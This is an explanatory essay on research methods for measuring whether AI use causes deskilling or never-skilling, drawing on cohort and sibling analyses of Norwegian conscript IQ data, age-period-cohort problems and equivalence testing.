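*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses a standard distinction from research on learning between performance, which is how well someone does while practising, and learning, which is the change that persists after a delay and under different conditions. Either can rise without the other. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues that Fan describes, school students with an AI tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Harder practice can have the opposite effect, leading to more mistakes during practice but better results later.

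Fan writes K₀ for a person's unaided skill at the start and K₁ for the same skill after a period of use. The change is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

A negative ΔK is an absolute loss. A relative loss is a ΔK smaller than it would have been without AI, which can happen even while the person improves. Suppose a new engineer catches 5 of 20 planted errors at first and 12 after a year of working with AI, but would have caught 15 after a year without it. Her ΔK is 7 instead of 10, a relative loss of 3 with no absolute loss. Never-skilling is a relative loss of this kind. AI has deskilled someone only if the loss is both absolute and relative, because people also forget things for reasons unrelated to AI.

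Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, defines two estimands that keep an AI tool's present help apart from its effect on later ability. (An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate.) The paper is about people who use AI to judge whether claims are true, a task close to checking AI output. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is

average delayed score after practice with AI − average delayed score after a named alternative

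To measure erosion, researchers randomly assign people to practise with AI or do something else. After a delay of perhaps one or two weeks, everyone judges new claims without the AI or an equivalent. New claims prevent people from relying on remembered answers, and the delay gives short-lived effects time to fade. The researchers must also specify what other help people may use, such as an ordinary web search, because working with sources and working from memory are different abilities.

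The Tool-Removal Cost compares scores straight after practice:

average score now with the tool − average score now without it

People judge some claims, chosen at random, with the tool. Trattner stresses that this quantity, despite its name, measures how much the tool helps at that moment. It doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill or become psychologically dependent.

Trattner illustrates the two estimands with invented numbers. On the delayed test, people who practised with AI and people who practised without it (active practice) both get 70% right, while people who had no additional practice get 60% right. The Tool-Removal Cost is 20 points. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is 70 − 70 = 0 compared with active practice, which is no loss, and 70 − 60 = 10 points compared with no practice, which is a gain. Both descriptions are correct, but reporting only one could mislead readers.

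Trattner uses the term "verification on loan" for a tool that helps now but leaves people no better or worse off later than the alternative would have. Users have the extra accuracy only while they have the tool. In the example, the label fits when the AI sessions are compared with active practice. The AI sessions still taught people something, since those who had them did 10 points better than people without any practice.

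Neither comparison shows whether anyone got worse. If all three groups had scored 75% on an equally hard test before the study, both the group that practised with AI and the group that practised without it would have lost 5 points. That would be an absolute loss, but AI would be an unlikely cause. Trattner warns against reading a before-and-after difference this way unless the researchers know that the two sets of claims are equally hard.

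Testing the worry about oversight requires comparing people who use AI with people who keep doing the work themselves, because the worry is that AI takes over the work that kept people skilled. Comparing AI users with people who get no practice shows whether working with AI teaches anything. This second comparison may also be useful to a company that has already handed all its coding to AI and wonders whether reviewing the output will keep its engineers competent.

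The Tool-Removal Cost can also rise either because the aided score goes up or because the unaided score goes down. Suppose people get 90% right with the tool and 70% without it, a cost of 20 points. If next year's model raises the aided score to 95% and the unaided score stays at 70%, the cost rises to 25 points, but people are as skilled as before. The cost would also be 25 points if the aided score stayed at 90% and the unaided score fell to 65%, which might well be a loss of skill. A study therefore has to report both averages as well as the difference.

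The order of testing can also distort the result. Trattner summarises a study in which people judged four claims with AI and then four without it. When the AI was taken away, accuracy dropped by 19 points for one version of the tool and 28 points for another. Because everyone used the AI first, tiredness or practice could have affected these drops, so they are not proper estimates of the Tool-Removal Cost. The AI was also always correct, so the study can't show how well people catch an AI's mistakes.

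### Whose skill the data cover

Fan argues that the existing evidence leaves out some of the people who matter most, and calls this the stock–formation gap. "Stock" refers to people whose skill in some area is largely formed and who use AI to apply it, while "formation" refers to those still acquiring the skill. The same person can be in both positions, like a senior engineer learning an unfamiliar programming library.

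Usage logs cover many established experts. Fan matched figures drawn from more than four million conversations with an AI assistant to the education that 670 American occupations require. Average exposure to AI was 12–13% in occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree or more, compared with less than 1% in those that need little preparation. These occupational averages don't show how skilled any particular user was, but they suggest that the logs mostly describe skilled work.

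The logs record what people asked for and what the AI produced, but they contain no test of what the users could do alone, before or after. Oversight depends on whether users can judge the AI's work, and the logs may not show this. An expert who delegates a task and could easily spot a mistake in the result may leave the same record as a novice who has no idea whether it is right.

Controlled trials test unaided skill, but mostly among students and other learners, with a few dozen to about a thousand participants. They can show that a particular way of using AI causes people to learn more or less in a particular setting, but not what happens to millions of people over many years. Fan therefore claims only that current measurements can't determine whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

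Fan is mainly concerned with learners, and so with never-skilling. The gap may be even wider for deskilling, because the people at risk are experienced professionals, who seldom take part in the trials. They do appear in the logs, but nobody tests them there. A trial that finds students learning less algebra with an AI tutor is some evidence about how future overseers will learn, but very little evidence about whether an engineer with twenty years' experience is getting worse at finding security holes.

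To close the gap, Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. Fan states in advance what would count as harm. People who leave most of the producing and checking to AI would have to do worse later without it, with larger losses among heavier users. This pattern would have to hold at several sites and after accounting for differences between people who choose to use AI in different ways, and randomised experiments would have to support it. Evidence of benefit would be that people who do the thinking themselves work faster and do as well or better later. Fan expects the results to vary with the task, the person's expertise and how they use the tool.

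### When a study finds no difference

Many studies will report no statistically significant difference between people who used AI and people who didn't. This means chance alone could fairly easily produce a difference as large as the one observed. The skill may still have weakened, because a small study can miss a large loss.

In the earlier example, engineers catch an average of 14 of 20 planted errors without AI and 12.5 after using it, with a standard deviation of 3. The drop of 1.5 is clearly significant with 100 engineers in each group, but not with 20. With 20, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from a drop of 3.4 to a gain of 0.4. If using AI really does reduce the number caught by 1.5, about two in three trials of this size will not show a significant difference.

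An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. They then check whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain of that size. The usual version, which Trattner recommends, uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin.

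If the margin is one error out of 20, a trial with 100 engineers per group passes only if the groups' averages differ by less than about 0.3, because the 90% interval extends 0.7 on either side of the measured difference. With 20 per group, the interval extends 1.6 each way, so the trial can't pass even if the two groups score the same. If AI truly makes no difference, a trial needs about 155 engineers per group for an 80% chance of passing.

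A statistically significant loss can still fall within the equivalence margin. In a very large trial, the interval might run from a loss of 0.1 errors to a loss of 0.7, which would show a real loss smaller than the margin of one error. If the whole interval lies beyond a loss of one error, the harm is large enough to matter. If the interval crosses the margin, the trial leaves that question open.

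Trattner's fact-checking study could not establish whether two versions of an AI tool had different effects or equivalent ones. One version gave its answer at once, and the other showed people evidence and made them judge the claim first. About eight days later, people who had used the evidence-first version had 21% lower odds of a correct unaided answer (the odds are the ratio of right to wrong answers). The 95% interval ran from 38% lower to 0.2% higher, so the difference narrowly missed significance. If people who had used the answer-first version got 70% right, that interval would correspond to scores between about 59% and 70% for the evidence-first group. An equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points was also inconclusive, so it would have been a serious mistake to report that the two versions had the same effect.

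The same caution applies to one criticism of the colonoscopy study. Margondai and colleagues report that critics pointed to two other measures that did not fall significantly, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, and argued that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the lack of a significant fall is evidence against a loss of skill only if the confidence intervals for those measures exclude a fall large enough to matter to patients.

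The choice of margin depends on how much harm a missed error does. Missing one more error in 20 may be tolerable when the errors are spelling mistakes on a website. But if a company's AI writes 1,000 changes a year that contain security holes, missing 50 more of them would count as no difference under the same margin.

### Matching the comparison to the question

"Unaided score" in the table means d′ on new cases without AI.

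| What has happened | Has capacity declined? | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| People have lost a skill they once had (deskilling) | Yes, in the individual | The same people's unaided scores now and earlier, on equally hard cases. To attribute the loss to AI, compare their change with that of similar people who kept doing the work themselves. |
| People have never acquired the skill (never-skilling) | Not in any individual, but yes in the workforce as skilled people leave | Unaided scores of people who trained with AI and similar people who trained without it, at the same career stage |
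| People try less hard or give up sooner | No, although it may lead to a decline | Unaided scores under ordinary conditions and when people must justify every verdict and gain from being right, along with the time they spend |
| Results drop only when the tool is removed | No | Scores with and without the tool, in random order, plus unaided scores from before the tool arrived and after people have had time to readjust |
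| AI output has become harder to check | No, for the kinds of error people could already catch | The same people's unaided scores on a fixed set of older errors and on errors from current models. The first stays level while the second falls. |

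## Comparing people born or trained in different years

To find out whether AI keeps new reviewers from learning a skill, researchers have to compare them with reviewers who trained earlier. Comparing groups born or trained in different years is called a cohort comparison. Intelligence researchers have made such comparisons for decades, with far more data than anyone has on overseers. They have measured large changes between generations but have found them much harder to explain.

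### The Norwegian test scores

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the 20th century. This rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. More recently, scores in some countries have begun to fall, which is called the reverse Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found a fall in seven European countries.

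Norway has one of the best records, because for decades nearly all young men there took the same test before military service. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) describes the test as largely unchanged since 1954. Its three timed parts contain 30 arithmetic problems, 54 questions on word meanings and 36 puzzles made of figures. *The Flynn Effect in Families* (2014) covers about 930,000 men born from 1950 to 1985, around 90% of those eligible, and about 50,000 more born from 1938 to 1940. Most took the test between the ages of 18 and 20.

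Men from two-child families averaged 106.3 IQ points if they were born in 1938–1940, 112.5 if they were born in 1974–1976 and 110.5 if they were born in 1983–1985. The fall undid about a third of the rise. In families with six or more children, scores rose by about 10 points and then fell by only half a point. Among all conscripts, the average rose by 0.32 points per birth year from 1950 to 1956 and fell by 0.18 points per birth year from 1976 to 1983. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, followed the series up to men born in 1991 and also found that scores began to fall after the 1975 cohort.

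This decline is not evidence about generative AI. Men born in 1976 took the test in the mid-1990s, and men born in 1991 took it around 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. The series still shows what a cohort comparison can and can't establish under very good conditions.

Comparing birth cohorts can reveal small, slow losses. The fall from 1976 to 1983 was about 1.3 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Most birth cohorts contain 20,000 to 25,000 men, so chance moves a cohort's average by only about 0.1 points. A randomised trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point difference. An employer that tests 50 new reviewers a year would be very unlikely to detect it.

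Even with this much data, a comparison over only a few years can be misleading. The average score for two-child families fell from 111.3 in the 1956–1958 cohort to 110.8 in the 1959–1961 cohort, then rose for another 15 years. With data from only those two cohorts, the drop could have been mistaken for a reversal of the trend.

### Why the trend does not reveal its cause

In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) blame the reversal partly on external memory aids, such as calculators and the internet, and on schools' move away from memorisation. They point out that IQ scores stopped rising just as schools and students began to rely on such aids. If they are right, the reversal would be a precedent for what AI might do to reviewers.

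The timing is weak support because many other things changed in the same years. In 1994, for example, Norway gave every teenager the right to upper secondary education. The first boys to turn 16 under the new rule were born in 1978, just after scores peaked, but that timing is not good evidence that more schooling lowers test scores.

*Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* (Van Hootegem, Røgeberg and colleagues, 2023) notes that pupils who use calculators at school get less practice at the written sums in the conscript test. That could well have lowered arithmetic scores. But word comprehension scores also fell, according to *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025), and calculators don't explain that decline.

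A strong correlation between two trends does little to show that one caused the other. Between Danish men born in 1940 and those born in 1980, the average IQ score rose by 8.9 points and average height rose from 175 to 180 centimetres. Across birth years, the correlation between average height and average score was 0.97, but among individual men it was only 0.26. Hegelund and colleagues used height as a rough measure of nutrition, which may have contributed to the rise in scores, but they warn that the correlation can't show that it did. Almost any two things that rise steadily over the same 40 years will be highly correlated. For the same reason, a fall in reviewers' scores as AI use rose would not be convincing evidence that AI use caused the fall.

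An average can also fall because the mix of people changes, as it did when juniors replaced seniors on the team of ten reviewers. Researchers call this a composition effect. Suppose a country has two kinds of family, whose sons average 105 and 95 points. If half the sons come from each kind, the overall average is 100. If the shares shift to 30% and 70%, the average becomes

0.3 × 105 + 0.7 × 95 = 98

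The country's average has dropped by two points although neither kind of family has changed. Researchers can remove this effect by weighting the new averages by the old shares, which gives 100 again. This works only for characteristics that someone has recorded.

Part of the rise in Norwegian men's scores was a composition effect. Men from small families scored higher on average, and small families became more common. *The Flynn Effect in Families* attributes about 20% of the rise between the pre-war cohorts and those of the early 1950s to this change, and almost none of the later rise. Most of the early rise therefore took place among men from families of the same size.

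*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) showed that the rise and fall in IQ scores also appear between brothers, which counts against genetic explanations. Many environmental explanations remain, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg say their analysis doesn't identify which is responsible.

### Age, period and cohort

Researchers who study change across generations distinguish three kinds of effect. An age effect comes from growing older, and a period effect comes from something that happens to people of all ages at a certain time. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born in different years, often because they grew up under different conditions. The three are hard to separate because

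cohort = year of test − age

Any two of these numbers determine the third. In the following table of invented scores, the average falls by two points per decade at every age.

| Age | Tested in 2000 | Tested in 2010 | Tested in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 (born 1980) | 98 (born 1990) | 96 (born 2000) |
| 30 | 100 (born 1970) | 98 (born 1980) | 96 (born 1990) |
| 40 | 100 (born 1960) | 98 (born 1970) | 96 (born 1980) |

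One explanation is a pure period effect, in which something about the times lowers everyone's score by two points per decade. Another is that people lose two points per decade as they age and each generation starts two points below the one born ten years earlier, with no period effect. In any given year, the 40-year-olds have lost four more points to ageing than the 20-year-olds but started four points higher, so the two groups score the same. Both explanations fit every number in the table. The first would be a reason to look for something that is harming adults now, and the second would be a reason to look at how children grow up.

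There are infinitely many explanations in between. As *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows, we can add any amount to the age and cohort trends and subtract it from the period trend without changing the fit. More data of the same kind won't help us choose among these explanations. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) concludes that the problem has no general solution, and favors assumptions that make sense for the particular case over an automatic procedure.

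Even a rough assumption can narrow the range. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumed only the direction of each trend, namely that exclusion from digital technology rises with age, falls over time and is lower among people born later. It then worked out the largest and smallest trends compatible with the data. Suppose people in the table above lose between zero and one point per decade as they age. Each generation must then start between zero and one point below the one born ten years before, and changes that affect all ages at once must account for a loss of between one and two points per decade. These ranges depend on the assumption about ageing being right.

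Sudden changes are easier to attribute to a period or cohort effect than steady trends are. If scores drop in every age group in the same year, it is probably a period effect. If they drop only among people born after a certain year, and the drop persists as those people age, it is probably a cohort effect. This distinction could help researchers study the effects of AI, which reached many workplaces within a few years, but they would need scores from several age groups.

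The Norwegian series covers only one age group. Nordmo and colleagues date the peak to the tests of 1993, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg date it to men born in 1975. Both dates describe the same peak, since men born in 1975 turned 18 in 1993. A change in how boys grew up would therefore have produced the same data as a change that affected all Norwegians from 1993 onwards.

The test itself could have caused such a change. Its arithmetic part switched to multiple-choice answers at a date that is disputed. *The Flynn Effect in Families* puts the switch in the early 1990s, very close to the peak, while Van Hootegem and colleagues put it around 1980. In Denmark, the average dropped by a full point between men born in 1991 and those born in 1992, just as the army moved its test from paper to computer. That drop is more than five times the yearly fall in Norway between the 1976 and 1983 cohorts.

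### Reviewers trained before and after AI

To apply the method to overseers, researchers can replace age with years of experience and birth year with the year someone started work. They then give the same test, without AI, to people who trained before and after AI tools arrived, and compare those with equal experience. For example, engineers who started in 2018 might take the test in 2021, and engineers who started in 2023, when AI tools were spreading, might take it in 2026, so that both groups have three years' experience. The 2018 group might catch an average of 14 of 20 planted errors, and the 2023 group 12.

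The two groups took the test five years apart, so a period effect could explain the gap. For example, the planted errors might involve a programming library that was common in 2021 but rarely used by 2026. Testing both groups in 2026 would remove this problem but would compare people with eight years' experence to people with three. No comparison of people who started in different years can hold both the test date and experience constant, because the year someone started is the year of the test minus their years of experience.

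Workplaces that never adopted AI can help to estimate the period effect. Suppose a company that bans AI tools for security reasons gave the same tests, and its engineers with three years' experience caught 14 errors in 2021 and 13 in 2026. The number caught at the first company fell by two. It would then probably have fallen by one even without AI, so AI may account for the other one. This assumes that the two companies would have changed in the same way without AI, which is doubtful if they do very different kinds of work.

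The comparison also needs scores from before AI, and an employer that didn't test its engineers in 2021 can't get those scores now. It can still test people who started in 2018, but they now have eight years' experience and may have worked with AI for the last three. The Norwegian army's scores can be used to study the Flynn effect because the army began testing recruits in 1954, to select soldiers, and hardly changed the test.

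A gap measured only at three years' experience also doesn't show whether the later group will catch up. *Testing Persistence of Cohort Effects in the Epidemiology of Suicide* addresses the same question in another field by separating cohort differences that last from those that disappear as people age. Repeating the comparison of reviewers at, say, six and nine years' experience would show whether the gap lasts. If it shrinks from two errors to one and then to none, AI has delayed the skill but not prevented it. As of December 2026, nobody who started work after ChatGPT's release has much more than four years' experience, so neither comparison is possible yet.

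### Other differences between the groups

The people who enter the profession may change. If AI makes programming easier to take up, more reviewers may come from short courses and fewer from computer science degrees. The average score could then fall even if AI hasn't harmed anyone's learning, as it did with the two kinds of family. An employer that records each reviewer's route into the job can correct for that difference, but not for ones it hasn't recorded, such as how much someone programmed as a teenager.

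A shortage of junior jobs could hide a loss of skill by making employers more selective. Suppose that, after the usual training, applicants would catch an average of 12 of 20 planted errors, with a standard deviation of 3, and that an employer can tell in advance who will do best. If it hires the top half, its recruits will average about 14.4. If it later has fewer openings and hires only the top fifth, they will average about 16.2. Even if AI then made each of the later recruits miss 1.5 more errors, they would average about 14.7, still slightly better than the earlier recruits. Real employers predict performance much less accurately, so the bias would be smaller, but in the same direction.

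The pandemic's effects are hard to separate from AI's because both affected many of the same people. A student who started a four-year degree in 2020 was taught remotely at first and had ChatGPT by the end. Waiting for graduates unaffected by the pandemic would take years, since an 18-year-old who starts university in 2026 was about 12 when schools closed. Comparing graduates of the same year who used different amounts of AI would help more, although they may differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy programming.

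Whether a study should count the effects of changes in university teaching depends on what it is trying to estimate. Suppose a university drops its course on access control because AI now writes that kind of code, and its graduates later miss stale permissions. AI is then a cause of the loss, even for graduates who have never used it. A government that wants to know whether the country will have enough competent reviewers needs this effect in the estimate. But the effect is a confound for an employer deciding whether to let its juniors use AI, because a ban at work wouldn't bring the course back. The same distinction applies when people never learn to review code because AI has replaced the job in which they would have learned it.

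Finally, the people who remain to take the test may not be typical of those who started. Even compulsory military testing has this problem. In Denmark, the share of men excused in advance on health grounds rose from 13% of those born in 1987 to around 20% in the youngest cohorts. The excused men tended to be worse off in ways that go with lower scores, so Hegelund and colleagues suspect that the apparent levelling-off in scores among men born after 1992 hides a further decline. In Norway, Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that more men were missing scores towards the end of their data and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the real decline was larger than in the raw figures.

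Reviewers leaving their jobs could bias the comparison in either direction. If the best ones leave for AI companies after two years, a test at three years will make the later group look worse than it is. If the weakest lose their jobs first, the group will look better than it is. Employers can check for this by testing everyone when they start and comparing the first scores of those who left and those who stayed. This check would miss the effect of people who left because they weren't learning, since their first scores might have been good.

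### What cohort comparisons miss

Each Norwegian conscript's score comes from a single test, so the decline shows that men born later scored lower than men born earlier did at the same age, not that any man became less intelligent. This makes the method suitable for measuring never-skilling, in which people don't develop a skill in the first place.

Comparing cohorts is much less suitable for measuring deskilling. When researchers compare engineers at the same level of experience, the scores of those who trained before AI were recorded before AI arrived. If these engineers later stop writing code and lose half their skill, the comparison will not change.

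Testing everyone in the same year can be even more misleading. Suppose engineers who started in 2018 could each catch 17 errors before they began to rely on AI and can now catch only 14, while engineers who started in 2023 and have always worked with AI also catch 14. The experienced engineers have become worse at catching errors, but their employer sees no gap between the groups and may conclude that AI has done no harm. To detect the decline, the employer would need the experienced engineers' earlier scores.

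## Comparing siblings, and the same person over time

When researchers compare people who trained in different years, they can mistake a change in who took the test for a change in what people learned. Comparing brothers removes much of this problem, because brothers have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home. Researchers have used this within-family design to study why Norwegian conscripts' scores rose and then fell.

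### The Norwegian brothers

One explanation for the fall was that less able parents had begun to have more children than other parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg realised that brothers' scores could test this. If this were the only cause, the national average would fall without any change within families, as in the earlier example of two kinds of family. But if something in boys' environment was lowering scores, a younger brother should score lower than his elder brother did at the same age, and the gap should grow with the years between them.

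They took the test scores of men born from 1962 to 1991 and used population registers to identify each man's parents and siblings. To measure the trend across families, they averaged the scores of first-born sons in each birth year. These averages rose until the 1975 cohort and then fell. The trend within families requires a model with four parts:

score = family effect + birth-year effect + birth-order effect + error

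In symbols, the score of son j in family i is

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + g(tᵢⱼ) + b(kᵢⱼ) + eᵢⱼ

where t is his birth year and k is his place in the birth order. The family effect f stands for everything that affects brothers equally, such as their parents' education. Subtracting the elder brother's score from the younger's removes it:

yᵢ₂ − yᵢ₁ = [g(tᵢ₂) − g(tᵢ₁)] + [b(2) − b(1)] + (eᵢ₂ − eᵢ₁)

The researchers therefore don't need to measure what the brothers share, or even know what it is.

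Researchers who compare brothers need to separate birth year from birth order, because a younger brother always comes later in both. *Older and Wiser?* reports that first-born Norwegians score about 3 IQ points higher than second-borns. *Intelligence test scores and birth order among young Norwegian men* compared 63,951 pairs of brothers next to each other in birth order, adjusted for calendar year, and found a gap of about 2 points. Upbringing seems to be the reason. According to Scientific American's *Intelligence Fostered by Firstborn Treatment*, second-born men who grew up as the eldest because their elder sibling had died averaged about 103, much like first-borns. If researchers ignored a 2-point birth-order gap between brothers born two and a half years apart, they would see a false decline of 0.8 points per year.

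Comparing brothers with different age gaps can separate the effect of birth order from the decline over time. Suppose younger brothers score 2.4 points lower than their elder brothers when they are two years apart and 3.0 points lower when they are five years apart. The extra three years account for the 0.6-point difference, a decline of 0.2 points per year. Two years of decline therefore account for 0.4 of the 2.4 points, which leaves 2.0 points for birth order.

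*The Flynn Effect in Families* describes a 2010 study by Sundet and colleagues that used this method on men born from 1950 to 1985. Trends are in IQ points per birth year.

| Birth years | Trend among all conscripts | Trend between brothers | First-borns' lead over second-borns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1956 | +0.32 | +0.26 | 1.5 points |
| 1960–1965 | about 0 | about 0 | about 2 points |
| 1976–1983 | −0.18 | −0.19 | 2.7 points |

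The trends between brothers did not differ significantly from those among conscripts in general. The method assumes that the age gap between brothers matters only because of the trend. Consistent with this, the gap made no significant difference to their scores from 1960 to 1965, when there was no trend. First-borns' lead also changed as expected. It was smaller when scores were rising, because the younger brother gained from being born later, and larger when scores were falling.

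Bratsberg and Rogeberg analysed the brothers' scores in two ways. They first used all the available scores and a simple model of birth year and birth order. Scores rose until around 1975 and then fell, but the decline was much smaller than the one across families. They then took only families whose first two children were boys and made several adjustments. One allowed the effect of birth order to change over time, for instance because more later-born children were finishing high school. Another dealt with the missing scores towards the end of the period. After these adjustments, the trends within and across families matched fully.

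Brothers' scores can help estimate what the missing men would have scored. Suppose the average is 100, brothers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the elder brothers of the missing men average 90. The missing men would then probably have averaged about 95, because brothers of low scorers tend to be closer to the average (regression to the mean). If the missing men are a tenth of the total and the rest average 100, the true average is 99.5. The raw average would be half a point too high, which is equal to nearly three years of the decline in the table.

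The full match is less certain because it appears only with these adjustments, not in the simple model. But it is supported by the earlier results of Sundet and colleagues, who found nearly identical declines for brothers and for all conscripts among men born from 1976 to 1983. Most of these men took the test before missing scores became a serious problem. This isn't fully independent confirmation, since both studies used the Norwegian army's scores.

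### Which explanations survive

These results make it very unlikely that a change in the mix of families was the main cause of the decline, whether because less able parents had more children or because immigration added families with different average scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also checked directly whether less able men were having more children, and found the opposite. *The Flynn Effect in Families* also compares brothers to argue against the theory that scores rose because fewer relatives were marrying each other. Less inbreeding would have helped all of a couple's children equally, so it would not explain why younger brothers gained on their elder brothers.

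The remaining explanations include schools, television, calculators and anything else that changed between the brothers' childhoods, as well as the test itself. Brothers born four years apart took the test about four years apart, so if its questions had become outdated in between, the younger brother would have scored lower without being less able. Wahlkrantz and Melin mention a recent reanalysis that attributes the changes in Norwegian scores partly to the test's properties.

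Among men born from 1976 to 1983, the decline between brothers was about a quarter of a point per year in families with up to three children and close to zero in larger ones. A good explanation for the decline should account for this difference, but comparing brothers can't identify the cause.

To test a particular cause, researchers need people who were exposed to it to different degrees for reasons unrelated to their ability. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) used the uneven spread of cable television across Norwegian municipalities. Boys with more access to commercial television scored lower on cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school, apparently because light entertainment took time from more stimulating activities. The study isolates the effect of television, which the comparison of brothers didn't separate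 from other causes, but it doesn't show that television caused the national decline.

### Siblings who use different amounts of AI

To apply the sibling method to AI, researchers would need siblings who do similar work but use AI to different extents. They would give both an unaided test and fit the model

difference in scores = a + β × difference in AI use + error

where β is the effect of each additional unit of AI use, and a absorbs any average difference between elder and younger siblings. In the following invented example, three pairs of siblings have worked as engineers for two years and take a test with 20 planted errors. For simplicity, birth order has no effect, so a is 0.

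| Family | Sibling who uses more AI | Sibling who uses less AI | Difference in weekly hours | Difference in errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 hours a week, caught 15 | 20 hours a week, caught 16 | 10 | −1 |
| B | 20 hours a week, caught 13 | No AI, caught 15 | 20 | −2 |
| C | 10 hours a week, caught 11 | No AI, caught 12 | 10 | −1 |

Between siblings, every ten extra hours of AI use go with one fewer error caught. An ordinary regression that treats the six engineers as unrelated gives the opposite result, about 0.6 more errors caught per ten extra hours, because family A's children are better at finding errors and also use the most AI. Comparing siblings removes family A's advantage from the estimate.

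The example works only because family background is the sole confound. But siblings choose how much AI to use, and one who finds reading code tedious may use more AI and would have learned less even without it. Economists had the same problem when they compared twins to estimate how schooling affects earnings. Bound and Solon, in *Double Trouble*, point out that differences in twins' birth weight are correlated with differences in both schooling and IQ, so twins with different amounts of schooling also tend to differ in other ways.

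Comparing siblings can even make this kind of bias worse. Frisell, Öberg and colleagues (2012), in *Sibling comparison designs*, showed that it does so whenever siblings are less alike in the confound than in the exposure, which here is AI use. In a simple linear model with one confound,

bias between siblings = ordinary bias × (1 − r_C) / (1 − r_X)

where r_C is the correlation between siblings in the confound and r_X is the correlation in AI use. If siblings have a correlation of 0.2 in their interest in code and 0.6 in their AI use, the bias doubles. With the two correlations reversed, it halves, and it disappears if siblings are identical in the confound. The intuition is that siblings with similar backgrounds would normally use similar amounts of AI, so when they don't, there is often a personal reason.

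*Association of caesarean delivery with offspring health outcomes* combined earlier studies with simulations and concluded that sibling comparisons may underestimate the link between caesarean birth and children's health, partly because mothers are older at later births. It found ordinary comparisons in large samples more reliable for this question.

### Errors in measuring AI use

If people make random errors when they report how many hours a week they use AI, the estimated effect of AI use will be smaller in any study, but especially in one that compares siblings. Much of the real variation in AI use is between families, and subtracting one sibling's hours from the other's removes it. The errors don't cancel, so they make up a larger share of the variation that remains.

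The amount of shrinkage depends on the reliability R of the measure, which is the share of the variation in reported use that is real, and on the correlation r between siblings' reported use. In a linear model without confounds, an ordinary comparison recovers a fraction R of the true effect, and a sibling comparison recovers

(R − r) / (1 − r)

With a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4, an ordinary comparison recovers 70% of the effect and a sibling comparison 50%. If AI makes people miss 1.5 more errors, the estimates will be about 1.05 and 0.75. A researcher who sees the estimate drop may wrongly conclude that family background explained part of the effect.

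Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated how often this mistake would happen. With these values and 2,000 pairs of siblings, about 90% of their simulated studies found statistically significant evidence of a family confound that did not exist. Larger samples make the false finding more likely. When the measure's reliability equals the correlation between siblings, the sibling estimate drops to zero, because all the measured differences between siblings are errors. Identical twins share all their genes, which removes more confounds, but their habits are also more alike. If twins' reported use correlates at 0.8, even a measure with a reliability of 0.9 recovers only half the effect.

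Usage logs may therefore be worth the trouble of obtaining. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and described their AI use right after the study, and some of their accounts disagreed with the logs. People asked about the past two years would probably be less accurate. Logs also have gaps, for example when someone uses a private account.

A recent dispute about social media shows how hard it can be to interpret a small sibling estimate. City Journal's *Social Media Hurts Kids’ Brains. Or Maybe Not?* (2026) describes a study that followed thousands of American children from the age of 8 to 11. Those who used social media more scored between a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation lower on cognitive tests two years later, after adjusting for their earlier scores. The blogger Jordan Lasker reanalysed the data by comparing siblings,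 and by comparing children with themselves at different times. Most of the effects were no longer statistically significant, although two of the comparisons of children with themselves still suggested harm. Lasker suggests that these two results might reflect changes over time that affected whole families, since the sibling comparison did not show the harm. That may be right, but errors in measuring social media use would also have shrunk the sibling estimates, so their lack of significance doesn't rule out harm.

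### Siblings who affect each other, or who both use AI

The sibling method also assumes that one sibling's AI use doesn't affect the other's score. Suppose two sisters used to review each other's code, and one of them starts using AI to write hers. She then finds two fewer errors on the test, and her sister, who has lost a practice partner, finds half an error fewer. The comparison shows a loss of only 1.5 errors, so it understates the harm to the sister who uses AI and misses the harm to the other. It can also overstate the harm, for example if the sister who doesn't use AI learns from correcting the AI user's mistakes. Sjölander, Frisell and colleagues (2016), in *Carryover Effects in Sibling Comparison Designs*, examined when such effects cause bias and how large the bias can be.

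*Assessing Outcome-to-Outcome Interference in Sibling Fixed Effects Models* (Mallinson, 2021) proposes a way to detect one version of the problem, in which one sibling's score affects the other's. A factor siblings share, such as their parents' income when they were small, should cancel out when researchers subtract one score from the other. If it still predicts the difference after accounting for both siblings' AI use, the siblings' scores may be affecting each other. The test fails if parental income helped one child more than the other, or if scores affect AI use, which could easily happen if people turn to AI because they are struggling.

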